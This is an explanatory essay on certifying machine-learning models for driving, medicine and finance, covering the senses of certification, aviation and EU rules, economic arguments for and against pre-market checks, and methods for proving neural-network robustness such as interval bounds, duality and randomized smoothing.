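# Certifying machine-learning models for driving, medicine and finance: trust, explanation and legal compliance

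## What it means to certify a machine-learning model

To certify a machine-learning model is to establish and record that it has a specific property, such as that it detects pedestrians in the rain or that an applicant's sex has no effect on a credit score. *Machine Learning Certification*, an undated introduction by researchers at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, reduces the task to filling in three blanks in a sentence that is, in essence: this model has property (a), up to threshold (b), over input range (c).

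Certifying a machine-learning model means settling on a specification and then checking whether the model meets it. The specification includes a property, which is the absence of some failure, such as bias, a privacy leak, or a wrong answer after a tiny change to the input. Ideally a developer would check every threshold and every possible input, but that would take too much computation, so somebody has to choose which ones to check.

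A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a camera image or an applicant's income and debts, and outputs a label or another number. The output depends on the model's parameters as well as its input. Neural networks are the most popular kind of model, and a large one has millions of parameters or more. An algorithm sets these during training, adjusting them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, distinguish three forms of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm finds patterns, such as clusters, in examples without answers. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples. A lane-merging program, for instance, improves through feedback on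 the consequences of its own manoeuvres.

A low error on the training examples is weak evidence of generalisation, which means good performance on unseen inputs, because a model can fit the training examples closely and fail on everything else. Developers therefore keep a second data set out of training and measure the error on that, as *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains.

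Here is the sentence with its blanks filled for a car, a diagnostic model and a loan model. The numbers are only illustrations.

- The pedestrian detector finds the pedestrian (a) in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters (b), on dry city streets in daylight at speeds up to 50 km/h (c).
- The skin-lesion classifier recognises melanoma (a) in at least 95 of 100 cases (b), on images of adult patients from two named types of camera (c).
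- A change in the applicant's recorded sex, with all else equal, moves the predicted risk of default (a) by at most half a percentage point (b), for every combination of income, debt and credit history within stated limits (c).

These statements need different kinds of evidence. The loan statement covers every combination of inputs within numerical limits, so a proof could in principle settle it. But it could be true even of a model that marks women down through a stand-in for sex, such as part-time work. The statements about the car and the skin lesions concern rates, and their input ranges are described only in words. Nobody can list every dry city street in daylight, so the evidence has to come from samples.

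RBC Borealis also gives a toy example in which the model is y = x² and the property is robustness, meaning that whenever the input moves by less than ε from a given x, the output also moves by less than ε. If x = 1 and ε = 0.3, inputs range from 0.7 to 1.3, and outputs must stay in the same range. The model fails because 1.3² is 1.69. It would also fail with a smaller ε, because the slope of the curve at x = 1 is 2, so a small change in the input produces roughly twice the change in the output. The same function passes if the input can move by only 0.14 while the output can still move by 0.3, since 1.14² is just under 1.3. The result therefore depends on the limits chosen for input and output movement, and RBC Borealis concedes that there is little literature on how to choose them.

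### A guarantee, an attestation or a permission

The word "certification" is used in at least three senses. When Tambon and colleagues searched research databases for work on certifying machine learning, the results included a paper on predicting which students will earn a certificate, and another that matched because its author had certified a thesis as their own work. Tambon and colleagues also use the word in more than one way themselves. They first define certification as written assurance from a third party, but a few pages later, when choosing search terms, they take it to mean any process that aims to ensure reliability and safety.

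One meaning of certification is a mathematical proof that the model meets the specification for every input in the range. Computer scientists often mean this when they call a model "certified". Producing the proof requires a suitable program and computing time, but does not require an institution.

Certification can also mean a kind of attestation, as defined in ISO/IEC 17000, the standard vocabulary from the global standards organisations ISO and IEC. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces its entries in a glossary. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", with accreditation excepted. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that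 a thing meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a third party as someone independent of the provider and with no interest in the thing as a user. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control still counts as the maker. An attestation issued by the maker is called a "declaration". According to a note to the definition of attestation, the resulting assurance does not, by itself, give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

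The remaining meaning is permission from a public authority to sell or operate something. Aviation authorities issue "type certificates" for aircraft designs, and many people will think of these first when they hear of a certified machine. ISO/IEC class regulators who protect consumers as second parties, along with purchasers, and have no term for second-party attestation. On a strict reading, then, a type certificate is not certification in the ISO sense.

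A skin-lesion classifier could have a mathematical guarantee, an independent certificate or regulatory approval without having the other two. Its developer might prove that no brightness change of up to 2% alters the label on any of 500 chosen images, even though no outsider has examined the product and selling it is illegal. An independent certification body might check the developer's records and test results and certify that they meet a published scheme, even though nobody has proved a theorem and the health regulator may not have received an application. Or the regulator might review a clinical study and let hospitals buy the classifier without a proof or an independent certificate. The law can also link them, for example by making an outside body's certificate a condition of sale.

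Certifying a model takes more than a mathematical guarantee about its behavior. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, describes a scheme under development in Switzerland and tries it out on such a skin-lesion classifier. The team extracted more than 230 objectives from 38 regulations and standards, with about 250 means of showing compliance. The methods they list include tests with simulated noise and abstract interpretation, a proof-like way of bounding a model's outputs over a whole region of inputs. But the scheme also requires design documentation, adherence to good-practice processes, and explanations suited to different readers, and a theorem about brightness doesn't help with those.

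### Tests, audits, accreditation and model cards

Several related activities are loosely called certification, and testing is the closest to it. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic of a thing according to a procedure, which leaves open whether the result is good enough. RBC Borealis distinguishes testing from certification differently. It describes testing as a search for counter-examples, with methods that range from random inputs to evolutionary search, and says that failing to find one guarantees nothing. This is right for a claim about every input but too harsh for claims about rates, like those for the car and the skin lesions, where a large, representative sample is the evidence one would want.

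An auditor gathers information about a system or an organisation and evaluates how far it meets the requirements. Certification also requires somebody to decide that the audit's findings suffice and to sign a statement.

Accreditation is a level above certification and covers the competence of the certifiers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by a working group of academics, auditors and companies, explains that a certification body typically needs approval from an accreditation body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada.

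A model card is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. Even an excellent model card is still the developer's own account. The working group also warns that people already misuse much of the published guidance on ethical AI for conformity assessment, although most of it was never meant for that purpose and is unsuited to it.

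Verifying a model means checking whether it meets its specification, and validating it means checking whether the specification and the model suit the real use. Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine-learning developers also use "validation" for the repeated checks they run during training to tune the algorithm. A model that a developer calls "validated" may therefore have passed only these tuning checks.

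### Models, products, companies and people

What a certificate means also depends on what it covers. ISO/IEC allow certification of almost anything, including a product, process, service, design, person or organisation. A car with an excellent pedestrian detector will still hit people if its braking software reacts too late, and a mediocre detector may be tolerable if the car's radar detects the pedestrians it misses. So certifying the model shows less about the product than it seems to, and vice versa.

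Even "the model" is ambiguous, because developers train one version on powerful computers and then convert it to run on small onboard ones. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, which compares American and European practice, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that the conversion can introduce subtle differences. Engineers have to check the converted version inside the larger system.

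Companies can also be certified. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. A company that meets it has shown something about how it makes decisions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group reports that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, and doubts that they will satisfy laws that require certification of a specific AI system. Its more basic criticism is that early drafts of such standards describe how to make and carry out decisions without settling what the decisions should aim for, such as safety, efficiency or profit. The group would like joint certificates that cover both the organisation and the product. Individuals can be certified too, but an engineer's qualification in AI risk does not certify the engineer's models.

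### Why learned models fit the older rules badly

Software certification is decades old, and avionics has one of the strictest forms. An aircraft maker writes down what the software must do and breaks this into increasingly detailed requirements, which programmers then implement. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). The standard also has a coverage criterion for tests, which aims to exercise all the conditions that contribute to each decision in the program. A line without a requirement, or a branch that no test has reached, might make the software do something nobody intended.

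Neither check works for a neural network. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition. Its behaviour depends on the learned parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Coverage is almost meaningless because every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

The underlying reason is that a model's behaviour comes from data. Vidot and colleagues, who include engineers at Airbus, give the example of a program that must recognise a runway. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look, because its appearance varies with the weather, the light and the sensor. Developers instead collect millions of images, in the hope that these will complete the requirements. Part of the specification is therefore in the data set, and mislabelled or unbalanced images can cause behaviour that can't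 be found by reading the code. A company that buys a ready-made model from a supplier may not know what data it was trained on.

The operating conditions are open-ended as well. Engineers call the conditions they design a system for its operational design domain. For the runway program, they must describe that domain and show that the images represent it, and neither task has an obvious end. Carmakers have faced a version of this problem, which the standard ISO 21448 covers as "safety of the intended functionality". A hazard can arise even though no part has failed, because the system is in a situation its designers did not build it for. Tambon and colleagues add that a learned program can do what it was trained to do and still not do what its makers intended.

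One review covered 217 papers from January 2015 to September 2020, with particular attention to transport, and sorted them into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct proposals for certification. It found that researchers were enthusiastic, but that they used a narrow range of data sets and models and mostly studied these topics in isolation. It concluded that there was then no method for certifying machine-learning software, if certification means written assurance from a third party.

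Aviation has made progress since then, but it still has no complete set of rules for machine learning. The *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA works case by case. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA picked it because its failure would do little harm. It has design assurance level D, near the bottom of a scale that starts at A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the two sides agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and that the network had to meet the normal standard of rigour. Such an agreement does not amount to approval of a product.

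Europe started with general rules. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, the agency extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

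Both regulators have taken part in work on a common technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and it is running late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now shows a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the two most critical levels. They also report the FAA's objection that the draft emphasizes the development process. The FAA would rather have evidence about the finished model: its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

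### The benefits its advocates claim

RBC Borealis says that certification can reduce the harm from model failures, establish trust in the model, improve explainability, and help with compliance with regulatory and legal requirements. At the end of its article, it adds that the explainability is "of the model's properties" and that the rules may be a company's own as well as the state's. It considers certification most important where a model's output can change somebody's life, such as in autonomous vehicles, medicine and finance.

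## Why certification is argued to matter most where decisions change lives

RBC Borealis argues that "life-changing impact" makes certification so important, but it does not define the phrase. As a working definition, the stakes of a decision rise with how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be, how hard it would be to undo, how many people it would affect, and how little they could do to refuse or appeal the decision. The stakes depend on how a model is used, so the same skin-lesion classifier is low-stakes when used to sort photographs for a textbook but high-stakes when used to decide who sees a dermatologist.

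Article 7 of the EU AI Act contains a similar test, which the European Commission must apply when it considers adding a use to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could affect, whether they can opt out, any imbalance of power, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. The Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. It must also consider the system's likely benefits.

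By these measures, a pedestrian is badly placed because she had no say in whether the car could drive on her street. A patient can get a second opinion if he knows a model was involved. A loan applicant can try another bank, although that bank may use the same model.

The four measures can conflict. Suppose one faulty model overcharges five million borrowers by €4 each, and another misses melanoma in five patients, who die. If we value a life at €4 million, each model has done €20 million of harm. Yet hardly anyone would call the two equally bad, because only the borrowers' loss can be undone. But few borrowers will notice a €4 overcharge and none will sue over it, so the overcharging could go on for years.

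Article 7 lists the intensity of harm and the number of people affected in the same criterion, without weighting them. One way to decide the case is to ask when each harm must be caught. Someone has to catch the melanoma error before it happens, whereas an auditor with access to the lender's records can find the overcharge later and have the money returned. The value of either check then depends partly on how many people are affected. But a small average harm can hide serious harm to some people. If the fault in the lending model also caused 2,000 of those borrowers to lose a mortgage, it would be high-stakes for them.

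### The argument in five premises

RBC Borealis does not argue for its claim at length. An argument would need at least these premises:

1. Errors are grave and hard to undo.
2. The people affected cannot judge the model for themselves.
3. Reputation and lawsuits correct a bad model too late.
4. Certification catches enough of the errors.
5. The harm it prevents outweighs its cost and the delay.

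If all five premises hold, somebody should certify the model before anyone relies on it. The first three usually fail for a low-stakes model. A bad film recommendation wastes one evening, and the viewer can see that it was bad and ignore the next one. But high stakes don't make premises 4 and 5 true, and those are harder to establish.

The best support for premise 1 is that death and many injuries are permanent. The best objection is that people make grave errors too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) points out that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, in crashes involving human drivers. The harm a model does should therefore be compared with the harm done by whatever it replaces. Whether a person can intervene also matters, because a classifier's mistake does no damage if the dermatologist overrules it.

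### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

Economists call the problem behind premise 2 the "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose a good diagnostic model is worth 100 to a clinic and costs 70 to supply, while a bad one is worth 20. The clinic cannot tell them apart, so it will pay only what an average model is worth. If 30% of the models are bad, that is 76, and the makers of good models can stay in business. If 60% are bad, it is 52, which is less than a good model costs to supply, so the makers of good models leave. Only bad models remain, the price falls to 20, and clinics that would have paid 90 for a good model can no longer find one.

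Makers of good models could try to show their quality by publishing their test results. In theory, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure is free, all but the worst sellers will disclose, and buyers will infer that those who don't are the worst. In practice, sellers choose which results to publish, and even an honest internal test can mislead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

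Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how well people cope with such a market. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 yes-or-no problems: ten skin images to check for cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each problem, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

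The groups also saw different information about the systems. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. With full disclosure, they saw a data quality score as well, which identified the remaining bad systems. Only one group of 30 people had full disclosure, and nine of its ten systems were bad.

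Without disclosure, people learned little, even though they found out after every problem whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Partial disclosure raised earnings per ten problems by 36.4 coins (about 1.2 more correct answers) with three bad systems and by 23.8 coins (about 0.8 more) with six. With nine, the gain was small and not statistically significant. People who saw accuracy scores earned more because they chose better systems. They did not delegate more often than the others.

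Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten problems, but people still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. In earlier studies of the same tasks, people working alone were right 50–60% of the time. Reluctance to delegate cost participants 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

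The experiment supports the premise that laypeople judge models badly. It probably understates the problem in medicine, where a patient may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. But it also exaggerates the problem, because few real products fail as conspicuously as a system that is right on 15% of yes-or-no questions. A user could do well by always choosing the opposite of that system's answer. Prices were also fixed, so the experiment could not show good sellers leaving the market.

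A stronger objection to premise 2 is that the buyer is often a professional. A hospital can test a model on its own past patients, and a bank can employ people to check its models. But these checks protect the patient or the applicant only if the buyer's interests match theirs. Better information might also help a driver choose the car that best protects its passengers, but that doesn't help the pedestrian, who is not a party to the sale.

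### Whether reputation and lawsuits come too late

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked heart arteries. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the European and American markets from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies checked that a stent was safe. The American regulator, the FDA, also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. Many stents were therefore on sale in Europe while their American trials were still running.

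This let Grennan and Town distinguish what doctors learned from trials and what they learned through use. European doctors' use of stents undergoing American trials grew and became less volatile over time, as one would expect if they were learning from the results. Their use of other stents showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town estimate that doctors learned practically nothing from using the stents, so reputations failed to form in this market. They do not find this surprising, because nobody was systematically recording which stent went with which outcome.

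Lawsuits have a different weakness. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who is more optimistic about a product's risks than the rest of society. They show that charging the developer for damage after it happens, much as a court would when awarding damages, does not align its incentives with society's. A developer who expects no damage also expects to pay nothing, so it releases the product. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator either to approve the product or to require a test on a limited number of users, and then use the test results to decide between full release and withdrawal.

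One objection is that some harms appear only in use, so holding a product back also delays the evidence of those harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this argument with a two-period model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first.

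Full adoption has a positive expected value here only if it can be reversed. In the first period, its expected value is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. By the end of that period, everyone knows whether the system is harmful. They drop it if it is, and otherwise, with a 60% chance, they keep it and gain 1. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, and the total is +0.34. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the second period has the same expected loss as the first, discounted to −0.18, and the total is −0.38.

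Gans was responding to Acemoglu and Lensman, whose *Regulating Transformative Technologies* recommends gradual adoption. In their model, society learns about the risks over time even if no one uses the technology, so it can learn by waiting. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they favour a tax combined with rules that at first restrict the technology to low-risk sectors.

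The stent case suggests that Gans's condition, that use must produce evidence, is harder to meet than it looks, because ten years of use by specialists produced almost none. Software has an advantage because it can log every decision, but a log of diagnoses is of little help without the patients' outcomes. Recording those outcomes well could bring large benefits. Grennan and Town estimate that European welfare in the stent market would rise by 15–18% in the extreme case where use was as informative as trials and monitoring cost nothing, compared with at most 3–7% from longer trials before approval.

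### How much a pass is worth

For premise 4, advocates can point to industries with a long history of certification. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a post from the British government's data-ethics centre, notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where regulators impose strict requirements. This is suggestive, but these industries also have trained operators, backup systems and thorough accident investigations, and it's hard to say how much of their safety is due to certification. CDEI also found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. Standards and assessment methods had to come first.

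The stent study offers a more direct measurement. Published clinical trials existed for 85% of FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients, compared with 20% and 280 patients for stents available only in Europe. Doctors evidently found the additional information useful. But because both regions required evidence of safety, the study could not measure the effect of safety checks. In a post for LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town also urge caution in extrapolating from stents. One difference is that machine-learning models, unlike stents, can receive software updates.

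The reliability of a pass also depends on how many of the systems on the market are bad. The accuracy score in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues worked like an imperfect certificate that passed every good system and a third of the bad ones. With three bad systems out of ten, eight passed, and one of them was bad. With six bad systems, six passed, and two of them were bad. With nine, four passed, and three of them were bad. The check was equally strict each time, but the risk that a system that had passed was bad rose from 12.5% to 75%. A certificate of fixed quality is therefore least reliable where bad systems are most common, which is also where certification is most needed.

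RBC Borealis itself admits that nobody knows how often to recertify a model as its inputs change, which counts against premise 4. A model that passes every check can still fail in a way nobody thought to test for.

### The cost of delay

The main argument against premise 5 is that certification takes time, and people may die while waiting for a model that would save lives. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that allowing self-driving cars slightly less safe than human drivers might eventually save more lives, if developers used the early deployment to improve them quickly. The following year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified a version of this argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, comparing a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

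Kalra and Groves argue that delaying self-driving cars leaves more human drivers on the road, who crash more often, and also delays the improvements that the cars gain from driving. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and the safety of ordinary cars. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most.

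The 2020 date has passed without such cars going on sale, but that doesn't affect the logic of the argument. The argument holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers from the start, or at least soon become so, and somebody has to establish that. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. So the argument counts against a very high threshold much more than against certification. A regulator could accept the whole argument, set the threshold at 10%, and still require proof that a car meets it.

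Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research.

Other critics, Bailey and Erickson (2019), object in *Selling AI* that promoters of self-driving cars cite the 1.25 million people who die on the world's roads each year as if the cars would work everywhere, and that they neglect other ways of reducing road deaths. The first objection does not apply to Kalra and Groves, who counted only American deaths. The second partly applies, because although they allow for ordinary cars becoming safer, they do not ask whether the same money and effort would save more lives if spent on something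 else.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that reducing deaths is necessary but not sufficient for self-driving cars to be safe enough. He imagines that they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car that has run a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, and thinks it would be right not to. In his view, a car has to meet several requirements at once, and exceeding one does not make up for failing another.

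Requiring longer trials for stents was worth the delay. American doctors had 11 stents to choose from, while European doctors had 39, and stents sold in both markets reached the United States about ten months later. Even so, Grennan and Town estimate that the best policy would have required trials at least 16–17 months longer than Europe's, which is statistically indistinguishable from American practice.

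### When certification pays

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the premises interact. A new model has a 20% chance of having a serious hidden fault. Certification costs €1 million and takes six months, during which nobody may use the model. The certifier never rejects a good model but misses some faulty ones. The harm column gives the net harm that a faulty model would do before someone withdrew it.

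Certification pays if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost plus the benefit lost through delay:

chance of a fault × share of faults caught × harm > cost + chance of no fault × months of delay × monthly benefit

| Invented case | Harm if faulty | Faults caught | Monthly benefit if sound | Harm prevented | Cost and delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | €50m | 60% | €0.5m | €6.0m | €3.4m | +€2.6m |
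| Appointment scheduler | €2m | 60% | €0.5m | €0.24m | €3.4m | −€3.2m |
| Melanoma classifier, weak certification | €50m | 20% | €0.5m | €2.0m | €3.4m | −€1.4m |
| Melanoma classifier where dermatologists are scarce | €50m | 60% | €2m | €6.0m | €10.6m | −€4.6m |

The simplest argument for certifying high-stakes models is that they can do more harm. The classifier and the scheduler differ only in this respect, and certification is worthwhile only for the classifier. The classifier in the last row is just as dangerous, but certifying it does more harm than good. High stakes can make delay more harmful, as well as errors, and patients there have little else to rely on while they wait.

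If certification took three months instead of six, the last case would show a gain of €0.2 million. The regulator could also let a few clinics use the model during certification. Financial regulators already allow similar trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, where firms can try new products on a limited group of customers, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

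The result is also sensitive to the chance of a fault, which nobody knows before testing. If that chance is 10% instead of 20%, certifying the first classifier loses €0.7 million instead of gaining €2.6 million. A developer who believes the lower figure and a regulator who believes the higher one will disagree about whether to certify, even if they agree about everything else in the table.

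## What can be proved about a model

A certifier who only tests a model can miss violations that a proof would rule out, but a proof requires someone to first state the property precisely. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form of such a specification, a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The task is to prove that every input meeting the first condition leads to an output meeting the second.

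Most of this research concerns one property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image with a known correct label if it gives that label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two levels, which a person would not notice. Researchers began studying this property after discovering adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that an otherwise accurate network mislabels them.

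Researchers can also study robustness by attacking the network and counting how often the attacks succeed. According to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), stronger attacks give stronger evidence, but only a certified defence offers a guarantee for every change within the limit. There are four main ways to get such a guarantee.

### Constraint solving

In constraint solving, a program called a solver searches for an input that breaks the property. In the toy example from RBC Borealis, y = x² at x = 1 with a tolerance of 0.3, the solver must find an x′ between 0.7 and 1.3 whose square lies outside that range. It might return 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so the property fails.

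If the engineer lowers the input limit to 0.14, the solver finds no solution, because the output does not reach 1.3 until x′ is √1.3, or about 1.1402. Since the solver has searched the whole range, this proves that no input within the limit brings the output to 1.3.

Many real networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once the solver fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the solver can check that case quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Solvers avoid checking most of them by showing that many units cannot switch within the given input range.

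Given enough time, this method always ends with a proof or a counterexample, so "unknown" only means that time or memory ran out. That can easily happen because exact verification is NP-hard (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026), and no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. RBC Borealis warns that some problems could take many years.

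### Abstraction

Abstraction replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the whole shape meets the specification, so does the model.

The simplest shape is an interval. Suppose the model is y = x² − x, the input lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and the specification requires the output to stay below 0.5. The function rises throughout this range, so its true outputs run from 0.49 − 0.7 = −0.21 to 1.69 − 1.3 = 0.39, and the model complies. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, with x² between 0.49 and 1.69 and x between 0.7 and 1.3. It then subtracts the largest x from the smallest x² to get a lower bound of −0.81, and the smallest x from the largest x² to get an upper bound of 0.99. This interval contains the true range, but it also includes values above 0.5 that the model never produces, so the answer is "unknown".

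The error arises because interval arithmetic treats x² and x as if they varied independently. A zonotope, a shape whose sides come in parallel pairs, keeps the link between them. We can write x as 1 + 0.3e, where e is between −1 and 1. Then x² is 1 + 0.6e + 0.09e². The last term lies between 0 and 0.09, so we can replace it with 0.045 + 0.045f, where f is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Subtracting x leaves 0.045 + 0.3e + 0.045f, which lies between −0.30 and 0.39. The upper limit is now exact, and the proof succeeds.

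Another remedy is to keep the intervals but split the input range. The four pieces 0.7 to 1, 1 to 1.15, 1.15 to 1.225 and 1.225 to 1.3 give upper limits of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.47, which also proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits the range wherever the bound is too loose, and repeats.

Intervals take little more computation than running the network, because the program calculates only two numbers for each unit. Zonotopes take more, since every new unknown adds a term to later calculations. Splitting the inputs takes rapidly more computation as their number grows. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs in a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels would give 2^3,072. For images, programs therefore usually split on whether a ReLU is on or off.

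Accepting looser bounds can make certification much faster. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compared a fast linear bound with linear programming, a slower and more precise method, on a small network that reads handwritten digits. In one comparison, the fast method certified pixel changes 9.5% smaller but took 127 milliseconds per image instead of 19.3 seconds. Even the slower method certified changes of only 0.025 on average, while the best attacks needed changes of 0.086 to alter the label. For changes between those sizes, there was neither a proof nor a counterexample.

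### Duality

Verification by duality replaces the search for a model's worst case with an easier problem whose answer is never too optimistic. For y = x² − x, let d = x − 1, so that the output is d² + d and the input limit is d² ≤ 0.09. We then drop the limit and add λ(0.09 − d²) to the output, where λ is a positive number we choose. Inside the permitted range, this term is zero or more, so the new maximum cannot be lower than the true one. Outside the range, the term is negative and penalizes breaking the limit.

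For any λ above 1, calculus gives the new maximum as 1/(4(λ − 1)) + 0.09λ. With λ = 1.5 this is 0.635, which is too high to settle whether the output stays below 0.5. With λ = 2 it is 0.43, which proves the property. The best choice, λ = 8/3, gives 0.39, which is the true maximum. Every such λ gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust λ step by step and stop as soon as the bound is low enough to prove the property.

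In this example the best bound is exact, but for a neural network there is usually a gap between the bound and the true worst case. If the bound breaks the limit, the answer is again "unknown". Narrowing the gap takes more computing time. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), a tight optimisation method took about 25 minutes per image on a small network, and a looser one took about 5 minutes. On networks that had not been trained with the looser method in mind, it could not rule out a successful attack for more than 90% of images. Developers who want a certificate therefore often use certified training, which trains a network to have tight bounds as well as accurate answers.

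### Randomized smoothing

Constraint solving, abstraction and duality need access to the network's internals, but randomized smoothing uses only its outputs. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much.

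If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability of at least p, no alteration smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of an alteration is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

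Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound from the sample and abstains if that bound is no more than one half. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and all the copies receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the program can certify a distance of 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. However complicated the network, the total computation is the number of copies times the computation for one run, but it grows quickly as the certified distance increases.

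The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% per image in this case. It applies only to the majority vote, so it doesn't cover the product if a company ships the original network alone. More noise extends the certified distance but makes the images harder to classify.

### Guarantees on average

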